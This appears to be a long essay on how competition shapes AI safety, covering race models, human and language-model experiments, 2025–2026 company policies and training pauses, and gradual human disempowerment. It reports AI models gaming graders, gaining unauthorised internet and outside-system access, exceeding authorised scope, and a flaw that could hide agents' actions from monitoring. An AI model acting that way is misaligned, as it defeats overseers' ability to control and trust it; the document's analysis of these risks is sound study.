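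In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. But the winner may then lose everything, and the chance of this grows with the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development. At the middle of three danger settings, the chance was 60% for a winner who chose unsafe development in every round and 30% for one who chose it in half of them.

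In Domingos and Han's study, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The theoretical benchmark predicts that unsafe play should fall from 98% to about 2% when the maximum danger rises from 60% to 90%, but there was no clear difference between people's choices at those two settings. People seemed to respond more to the race itself. They were more likely to be unsafe after their opponent had been, and when they were behind. The evidence for these patterns is weaker because Domingos and Han found them by exploring the data afterwards, rather than predicting them in advance.

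If the patterns hold up, they count against the expectation that danger alone will restrain developers. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's account better, since a player who responds to an opponent's last move can be led to show restraint as well as to race.

The language models differed widely. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 17% of the early rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe in 54%, close to the human average, and three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model mostly used a few patterns of play, while people used the full range.

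Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five models, and unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played unsafely more often in last place (33% of the time) than in the lead (20%), as people tend to do. But the pattern reversed when the prompt gave the company's executive certain attitudes to risk.

Some of the models probably did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. When they showed it the consequences of each choice for the coming round, its unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%. They did not report the same test for the larger models, so the models' choices are weak evidence of what AI systems would do if they were running a real company.

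The game also differs from the feared race because a disaster hurts only the winner, and the loser keeps its earnings whatever happens. Players therefore risk only their own winnings, which should make them more careful than developers who can pass the danger on to others. But people who would gamble with their own winnings might hesitate to risk everyone else's lives, and the experiment can't test this.

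### If the assumptions change

In the models of Armstrong and Tan, one winner takes everything or nearly everything. The AI market has not looked like that so far, since several companies earn money at once and the lead keeps changing. In Gan's model, a company that arrives a year before two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If arriving early matters half as much, companies put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If it doesn't matter at all, the risk is 12%, which is still twice the risk under a common rule.

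Giving the follower a larger share of the prize has a similar effect in Tan's model. In the earlier example, if the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the point at which players rush to deploy rises from 20 to 40. By Tan's formulas, the suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 45%. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits that depend on who is ahead, with no final prize, and they still race if the danger is low.

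Rivalry reduces safety even when the race has no single winner, but by much less. The size of the reduction depends on whether advances in AI speed up further AI research. If they do, companies may expect a short lead to become permanent, which gives them good reason to treat the race as winner-take-all.

None of these models includes customers who leave after an accident. Adding them to the model of Armstrong and colleagues can greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose a company that causes a disaster also incurs a penalty as large as the value of winning, and that the lead is again 0.2 and the enmity 1. If the leader's safety level is 0.7, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.5. It would then have roughly even chances of gaining 1 and losing 1, which is no better than letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2 without losing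 the race, and the risk falls from 80% to 30%.

The penalty works because it falls on the company responsible and not on its rivals. Customers can impose such a penalty for a leaked database or a coding agent that deletes a company's files. They can't if nobody can tell which company's model was at fault, or if the first serious accident is so destructive that they can't respond afterward. Tan calculates that private liability would have to reach twice the disaster's cost to one player to eliminate the suicide region. If a disaster killed most people, no company could pay, and there might be no court left to make it pay. Tan replies that the threat of liability would still deter careless deployment, because a developer can't know in advance whether a failure would be minor or catastrophic. That seems plausible for companies that expect to be sued, but less so for one that expects to be more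 powerful than the courts.

Market pressure may therefore make AI companies careful about ordinary faults, but the models' conclusions about catastrophes would mostly still hold. It could also mislead people, since a product that rarely makes mistakes looks safe even if its developer has never tested it for a hidden loyalty.

Safety does not always slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 model, suggested that teams would have to make their AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. An AI that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell.

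Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down. No team gains by going below that level, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 can now choose a safety level of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 without falling behind, and the risk falls from 80% to 50%. But teams still drop the precautions that do slow them down, except those the leader's advantage leaves room for. The more safety depends on long tests, delayed releases and decisions not to build a model, the less the other precautions help.

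Making safety research more productive can also tempt companies to go faster. When Gan made it 25% more productive, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63% if the companies had kept their old speed. To go faster, they raised the share of their computing power that went into research from 50% to 61%, and the risk fell only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, the added speed cancelled between about a quarter and a third of the benefit. Raising the share of computing power that every company used for safety from 5% to 25% had a bigger effect, but the companies again moved resources into research, and the risk was still 54%.

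Slowing down can increase the danger. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from having a powerful system in use, and it builds up month by month. Delay reduces the total danger only if the company learns enough about safety in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure. When Gan assumed that companies learned nothing in that time, neither the racing companies nor those under a common rule had any reason to slow down.

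## What AI companies did under competition in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI developers stayed within a few months of one another in 2025 and 2026, so those years are a reasonable test of whether rivalry erodes safety margins. If it does, companies this close together would loosen their safety commitments, and none would stop work while the others continued. Anthropic and OpenAI did make their written commitments depend on what rivals do, but both also briefly stopped some of their most valuable work.

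### Commitments that depend on rivals

In 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, ended that commitment. Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The policy now includes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

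An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic would still delay. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

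The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, or against one whose precautions Anthropic can't assess. Fudenberg and Koh's firms follow a similar strategy, matching a rival that holds back and racing one that doesn't. The appendix has the same weakness as their strategy. If every developer adopted it and none could prove that its precautions worked, no developer in a close race would have to delay.

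Under the appendix, competition can also raise standards. If a competitor introduces a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This commitment doesn't cover expensive precautions, which companies are likely to drop in a race.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, describes a second reason for the change besides competition. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The new version also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with public comments from outside reviewers in some cases. By July the policy had reached version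 3.4, which kept the appendix on competitors.

OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

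The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total. The more dangerous the rival's release, the easier it is to justify relaxing requirements. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change that made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its pauses in August 2026.

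Some evidence also suggests that testing got shorter. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly cut its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. GPT-4 led the field for about a year after its release, so the reviews apparently shrank as rivals caught up, as the erosion argument predicts. But OpenAI was also automating more of its testing, and a shorter review is not necessarily worse if it includes more tests.

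### What the companies stopped

Most of the details come from the companies themselves, mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

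| Company, 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Cost the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Faulty training tasks; fear of attackers | Changes to training tasks, for about a month; most new product features | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy |
| OpenAI, July and August | The attack on Hugging Face; the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | "Great cost and delays" to research; monitoring that takes extra computing power |
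| Anthropic, August | Claude models' unauthorised access to outside systems | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | No figure |

The Astra case is the best evidence that a company can keep a written commitment under competition. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It then slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI declared the possible danger more than three weeks before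 it concluded that Astra had reached the level, whereas GovAI's argument about Anthropic's old policy suggests that a company in this position would avoid declaring it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost a modest amount. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites outside experts who put its computing cost at $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring may cost more over time, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If half of a research cluster's work needed such monitoring, the overhead would equal about 10% of the cluster's original workload and would continue after training resumed.

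In the spring, Anthropic took people off product work as well as research. It moved researchers from training to security and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. The freeze on training tasks stopped changes to the tasks but did not halt training. During the month of the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as letting a model earn a reward by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

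When Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models in August, it also lost a source of information about how dangerous those models were. It resumed the tests after asking the testers to adopt stricter precautions, such as checking before each test that the model could not reach the internet.

The companies' accounts also show that some precautions had been weak. Anthropic wrote that by spring it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and that its staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty ones. Its hacking tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence. OpenAI had not monitored all the training and other work in which models used tools. Neither company attributes these gaps to competition, and growing companies make mistakes without it. Still, the race models predict that developers will let their output grow faster than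 their checks, as happened here, and the later pauses partly repaired the damage.

OpenAI and Meta also held back finished or nearly finished products. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, according to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though in August he had argued against policies that delay American releases.

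### Whether rivals gained ground

OpenAI suspended training in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws. It also reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

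Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI during those 11 days. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model 58 on its general index, compared with 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. The pause can't have caused this, because Anthropic must have done nearly all the work beforehand. If pausing did set OpenAI back, the effect would appear in its later models.

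The loss is probably small. A developer that makes no progress for 11 days while capability doubles every four months falls behind by about 6%, according to the formula for lead and doubling time. If capability doubled every week, the same pause would leave its rival three times as capable. Companies can pause this long now without falling far behind, but they might be unwilling to do so during a rapid acceleration, when they would probably need such pauses most.

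The pauses are also weaker evidence than they seem that a company would stop alone. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading laboratory, after OpenAI, to reveal a pause, and the two companies' summer pauses came within weeks of each other. Each had just had a similar embarrassment, and each could expect the other to be busy with repairs. OpenAI may also have thought that Astra put it ahead, in which case it was giving up part of its lead, as a leader can in Armstrong and colleagues' model. OpenAI's September pause is better evidence, since no rival is known to have stopped training at the same time.

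### Law, liability or conscience

The law explains little of this directly. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, in which it includes California's law on AI transparency and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government of the Astra delay voluntarily. But the threat of new law may have mattered. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes American lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that August. A company that expects such a bill has a reason to show that it can stop without being legally required to.

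Customers seem to have had more influence on what the companies kept running. OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products during the August pause, so most users would have noticed nothing. Anthropic's spring freeze on new features was a greater commercial sacrifice, but self-interest can still explain it, because Anthropic was protecting its models from theft, and a stolen model could help a competitor as well as a criminal.

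Liability better explains the summer pauses. Hugging Face knew someone had attacked it, and investigators could trace the attack to OpenAI's agents. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Any of them could sue OpenAI or stop being a customer. Markets and courts can punish this kind of harm, so the pauses are weaker evidence of how companies would treat a catastrophe.

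It is harder to tell whether conscience played a part. In February, months before the public incidents, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks. No customer or court had asked it to, but it also had a commercial reason, since a model that games its graders is a worse product. At OpenAI, the existing rule on Critical models probably influenced what the company did, whatever its managers felt, because ignoring a published promise just after a well-known accident would have been embarrassing.

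Anthropic's August pause also shows that written commitments can be a poor guide to behaviour. Six months after dropping its general promise to stop, the company stopped some training anyway. It cited the incidents and did not claim to be in the lead. An outsider who read only the policy would have expected less restraint than Anthropic showed, and could expect too much next time.

### No industry without rivals

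We can't observe how AI companies would have behaved in these years without competition. A single developer might have paused for six months after the Hugging Face attack, or it might have kept the attack secret because it had no competitor to exploit a later leak. In Gan's model, racing companies finish 51 months sooner than companies under a common rule, and pauses of two or three weeks are far too short to distinguish between the two cases. The loosened policies don't show whether competition was the cause either, since a monopolist can also abandon a burdensome promise.

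The public record is selective too. Companies announce the pauses they make but don't publish the proposals to pause that they rejected. Better evidence would come from one company's internal records over time. If the company tested similar models for fewer days whenever a rival was about to release something, competition would be the most likely reason. Outside auditors could check this using dates and test logs, without seeing the models.

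Without such data, researchers have asked experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. Participants rated the severity of 24 risks over five years, each rating only the risks they knew about.

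One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation, the danger that competing AI systems are supposed to prevent, averaged 3.47.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Existing practices continue | Practical precautions added |
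|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |

A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it need not kill anyone. The 95% intervals for the first column are wide and largely overlap, at 12.0% to 21.6% for competition and 12.1% to 24.8% for centralisation. The experts' estimates therefore don't clearly show which danger is worse if nothing changes.

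The experts did expect precautions to help more against racing than against concentrated power. The figure for competition started slightly lower and fell further, so the difference can't be explained by Saeri and colleagues' warning that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. The experts may think rules can restrain a race more easily than they can take power from those who already hold it. One participant wrote that the entities developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes centralisation hard to reverse by technical means.

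These percentages are opinions, and they may be too high. Specialists in a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The survey also described the precautions only briefly, so participants may have imagined different ones. Participants answered before any of the 2026 pauses, when no leading developer had yet shown that it would stop training its best models for even a week.

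## How competition pushes people out of work, decisions and government

The pauses of 2026 followed cases in which models had misbehaved or looked too dangerous to release. A model that does exactly what its owner wants gives nobody a reason to pause, but it can still make people unnecessary. Once it does a job faster or more cheaply than a person, an employer who would rather keep the person may have to replace them to keep up with competitors. Ministries and armies face similar pressure from foreign rivals.

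### From one task to a whole industry

Suppose several insurers use AI to decide claims, and each pays a person $4 to check each decision. The AI makes a $500 mistake in 2% of claims. If the checker catches every mistake, checking saves an average of $10 a claim, so all the insurers keep doing it. The next model makes a $500 mistake in only 0.5% of claims. Checking now saves $2.50 a claim and still costs $4, so one insurer drops it. That insurer can cut its prices by $1.50 a claim and pay customers in seconds instead of days. The others can copy it, accept lower profits or lose business.

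The insurer has counted only the mistakes it pays for. If the AI wrongly rejects a claim and the customer never appeals, the insurer saves money. The checker might still be worth $4 to customers as a group, but a company that kept one for their sake would have higher costs than its competitors.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects companies to give up larger decisions in the same way. They check the AI's work carefully at first, then stop after it has gone months or years without needing correction. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions may then just ask it for a new campaign. Vague tasks like this need broad permissions, so the company gives the AI access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to grant these permissions fall behind their competitors.

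*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for human work has stayed near 60% of national income for over a century. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI does the work and people lose their wages, they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want.

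Companies and workers may also respond to AI before it is ready. If an insurer expects to automate claims within five years, it has little reason to train new assessors, and young people have little reason to learn the job. When the AI arrives, fewer people can do the work, which strengthens the case for using the AI.

### How quickly market shares change

Suppose companies that keep people in their decisions start with 95% of a market and grow 5% a year, while companies without people start with 5% and grow faster. The two groups reach equal size after

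years = ln(95 ÷ 5) ÷ ln((1 + faster rate) ÷ (1 + slower rate))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly growth of companies without people | Years until the groups are equal | Size of the companies with people by then |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 156 | about 2,000 times their starting size |
| 10% | 63 | 22 times |
| 15% | 32 | 4.9 times |
| 50% | 8 | 1.5 times |

If the growth rates hold, the companies with people fall to 5% of the market after the same number of years again. They never shrink in absolute terms. Growing at 15%, they are almost five times their original size when they lose their majority. Their staff could therefore see three decades of growth while losing most of their influence over the market.

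Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay rich or grow richer but control a falling share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though cheap entertainment and medicine might still be plentiful.

The calculation leaves out companies that start with people and later remove them. If one in twenty of the companies with people did this each year, and then grew at 15% like the other companies without people, the two groups would reach equal size in less than nine years instead of 32. Imitation could therefore matter more than growth, and a market could change quickly without any large bankruptcies.

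The more doubtful assumption is that removing people causes the faster growth. A company might get most of the benefit by using good AI while its managers still make the few decisions that matter most. If keeping those managers slows its growth only a little, the change could take centuries, as the first row of the table suggests. The arithmetic also assumes that the difference in growth lasts, but a company finds it harder to keep growing at 50% a year as it runs out of customers, chips or electricity.

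### What competition might select for

The worry that competition could remove what people value is older than today's AI. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a population of digital minds, some copied from human brains and running on computers. To work more efficiently, these minds might hand more and more of their thinking to standard software modules, until nothing conscious was left. Or they might stay conscious but lose humour, love, art and play, because minds that spent all their time working would multiply faster. The result could be a technologically brilliant society with nobody in it whose welfare mattered. Bostrom thought only a singleton could steer this kind of evolution, though a singleton would have dangers of its own.

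Bostrom was mainly concerned with what future minds would be like. Hendrycks applies the idea to AI products that compete for users. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. They differ in goals and ability, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers use some far more than others.

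Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish AIs, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and more, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives a less sinister example. An AI that helps researchers build a more intelligent successor, which people understand less well, counts as selfish because it reduces human control.

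People choose which AIs to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, but Hendrycks argues that competition largely determines their choices. A manager who wants a cautious agent but needs a profitable one will buy the profitable one. Hendrycks accepts that selection would be weak if AI systems changed slowly, if there were few different kinds or if they faced little competition.

Those exceptions matter a great deal. Today a few developers make the leading models, and each can retrain a model and replace millions of copies at once, which gives them more control than a dog breeder has. Customers also dislike agents that lie to them or expose them to lawsuits. When Anthropic corrected the training tasks that had rewarded cheating, it selected against a trait that its own training had favoured.

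The evolutionary argument is stronger for open-weight models, because thousands of operators can modify them and no developer can recall them. Distributing AI among more independent operators makes it harder for any one of them to seize control, but it also creates more chances for someone to make a version that spreads because it ignores other people's interests.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focuses on the economy around AI systems rather than the character of each one. In his first story, competing firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it begin to fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with one another, until companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing form a "production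 web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

At first, people receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone sees the danger, nobody can shut the companies down, and they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

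In another version of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In a third, banks automate instead of being bypassed. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper until stricter countries give in. In a fast version, which takes little more than a year, organisations run entirely by software give away houses, and most people are delighted.

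All the stories end the same way, because competition rewards faster production no matter who provides it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, if one company were fixed or closed, another could take its place. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, as well as build AIs that care whether people survive.

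The ending of Critch's scenario is less convincing than the middle. A company whose AI obeyed its shareholders would not knowingly use up the oxygen they breathe. Critch gives the companies opaque goals left over from their training, which looks like ordinary misalignment. Governments also regulate companies for much smaller harms, and honest AI advisers would warn them about this one in advance.

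However, this loss of control could happen even if the AI is obedient. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week to correct its course. A competitor stops holding such meetings and closes deals while the first company's AI waits for approval, so the board tells its AI to stop waiting. The AI may warn that it will make more choices the board would have disliked, and the board may tell it to go ahead anyway. The board then loses track of the company, even though the AI has followed its instructions. Every board might prefer that they all kept the meetings, but a board that kept them alone would lose business to its competitors.

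Part of Hendrycks's argument also doesn't depend on AIs disobeying, since he counts an AI that puts people out of work as selfish even if it has no concept of a person. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that society can drift away from human interests while each AI successfully pursues its assigned goals. Better alignment would therefore prevent some of the worst outcomes but would not remove the pressure to hand over decisions.

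### Why a government might stop listening

A government usually depends on its people for money, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has done much to make states responsive. Rulers had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed willing soldiers. Even a dictator has to avoid provoking the police and the army, whose members have families among the population.

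Suppose taxes on wages and household spending supply 80% of a government's revenue. In a long general strike, the government would soon run out of money, so ministers would have to negotiate. If a dozen AI companies supply that 80% instead, the government can wait out the strike, and ministers have more reason to please the companies than the strikers. Buterin warned that robot police and soldiers would not refuse orders the way humans might. AI surveillance might also stop protests before they began.

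Elections could continue through all this. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly rely on AI to draft, explain and implement them. A citizen who wanted to challenge a decision might need another AI just to understand it.

Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with the example of "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can use the income to keep the army and powerful families loyal. But oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the government's dependence on citizens that helped create them. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its citizens still pay taxes, run the ministries and serve in the army.

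Foreign rivalry adds to the pressure. A country that waits for human approval before each military decision may lose to one that doesn't. Keeping people in the process may not help much, as Critch illustrates with a story about two countries that use AI to detect attacks. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, people watch the screen but have public orders to retaliate whenever it reports an attack, so they have jobs but don't make the decision. In both versions, a false alarm starts a catastrophic war.

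Governments could try to protect people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. A government has more power over people when it can stop their income than when it relies on their taxes. The payments would be safer if they came from shares that people owned outright, although a government could seize those too.

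### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture (beliefs, customs and art). A belief that badly harms the people who hold it has usually died out along with their community. This is a weak safeguard, since many cruel ideologies have lasted for generations, but it has limited the damage somewhat. If AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and act on them, a harmful idea might spread without healthy people.

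In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can make Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behave like Sydney. The harm has been small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining. This early case shows that a pattern of behavior can pass from one company's model to another's, but it doesn't yet show that this can happen without human interest.

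Competition affects culture more directly through AI companions. A program can offer patience and affection at any hour, which few friends can. Each person who prefers it may be making a reasonable choice, and a company that makes its companion less absorbing may lose users to one that doesn't. But if many people chose companions over friends, they would have less practice at organising with one another, which they would need to resist the changes in the economy and the state.

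### Whether people could still earn a living

Economists' standard reason to doubt that machines will make human work worthless is comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trading with someone who is better than they are at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. To teach a lesson, the AI gives up 10 reports, but the person gives up only one. If AI capacity is scarce, it makes sense to let the AI write and the person teach.

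This ensures that the person has something useful to do, but not that the work pays enough to live on. If the AI teaches ten lessons an hour and its time costs $50 an hour, each lesson costs $5, and a person who teaches one lesson an hour can't charge much more than that. When the price of the AI's time falls to $5 an hour, the person's pay falls to about 50 cents an hour. Horses could still pull carts after farmers bought tractors, but the work most of them could do was worth less than their feed.

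The effect on workers depends heavily on how scarce AI remains. While chips and electricity are in short supply, companies will save them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Wages could rise for a time. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by earlier economic simulations, pay grows during the first part of automation and then collapses before machines can do every task. If that is right, years of rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe from being replaced.

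Customers may also prefer humans for some jobs. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still follow human champions and show little interest in matches between programs. Many patients would probably prefer a human nurse, and many parents a human teacher, even at a higher price. This demand could keep many people employed, but only if customers have an income. Having a job also would not give people any more say over an automated army.

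### Income from capital

People who own part of the AI economy could live on its profits without working, and competition would do little to prevent this. Suppose one group of investors spends 5% of its returns on supporting people and reinvests the rest, while a second group reinvests everything and grows 15% a year. The first group then grows 14.25% a year. If it starts with 95% of all capital, it would take about 450 years to lose its majority.

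This suggests that companies could support people at little cost, but might lose business by waiting for them to make decisions. An insurer that gives 5% of its profits to former employees barely falls behind, but one that takes three days over a decision its competitors make in three seconds may lose most of its customers. Competition therefore pushes people out of decision-making much more strongly than it lowers their standard of living. It could plausibly leave people well off with little to decide, as in Buterin's reading of the Culture novels.

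Income from capital is less reassuring for people who own no capital, and most people own too little to live on. Owning shares also gives less control than it seems to. Many shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and they would know even less if AI traded and reorganised the companies faster than anyone could follow. Shareholders who can still replace the management have power, but to use it they have to notice that something is wrong, and they may be reluctant to act if replacing a fast AI with a slower one would cost them half their savings.

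### Law as protection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about giving machines the right values and more about sharing a legal system with them. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that even vastly superior robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the robots robbed or killed humans living on savings, they would weaken the rules that protected their own property. Working people today could overpower retirees and take their pensions, but they rarely consider it.

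Hanson's argument favours competing AIs over a singleton, because a singleton would have no equals and so would not need rules to protect it from them. It also explains why obsolete people might stay rich for a long time. But the comparison with pensioners is too optimistic. Workers have reasons to treat pensioners well, since they expect to grow old themselves, they love their parents, and pensioners vote. Machines might have none of these reasons to treat obsolete people well.

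A legal system can also protect some people's property reliably while taking other people's. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while their governments took land from Indigenous nations, often in breach of treaties, and the settlers' own property rights survived. AI-run companies could similarly respect each other's property but not humans'. They might not have to break the law if they could lobby for new taxes, zoning rules or compulsory purchases that gradually transferred land and energy away from humans. The law protects people better while they still write it and control those who enforce it.

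### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not replace people rapidly. They distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and spreading it through the economy. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and in risky fields such as medicine they have to prove that a system is safe. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's spread to take decades too, with more and more people employed to direct and check it.

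They also dispute the claim that competition rewards companies for dropping oversight. A poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, so a business that drops oversight too early may lose money. OpenAI's costly pauses after the Hugging Face attack partly support this.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is good evidence against a sudden change, but weaker evidence against a gradual one. The 15% example takes 32 years, about as long as the slow adoption they describe. In the insurance example, checking made business sense until the AI improved. If AI keeps getting more reliable, the work of supervising it may shrink just as the work it replaced did. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will far outperform people at judging uncertain, complicated situations. This is the main disagreement, because a human supervisor who still adds something useful gives the company an advantage.

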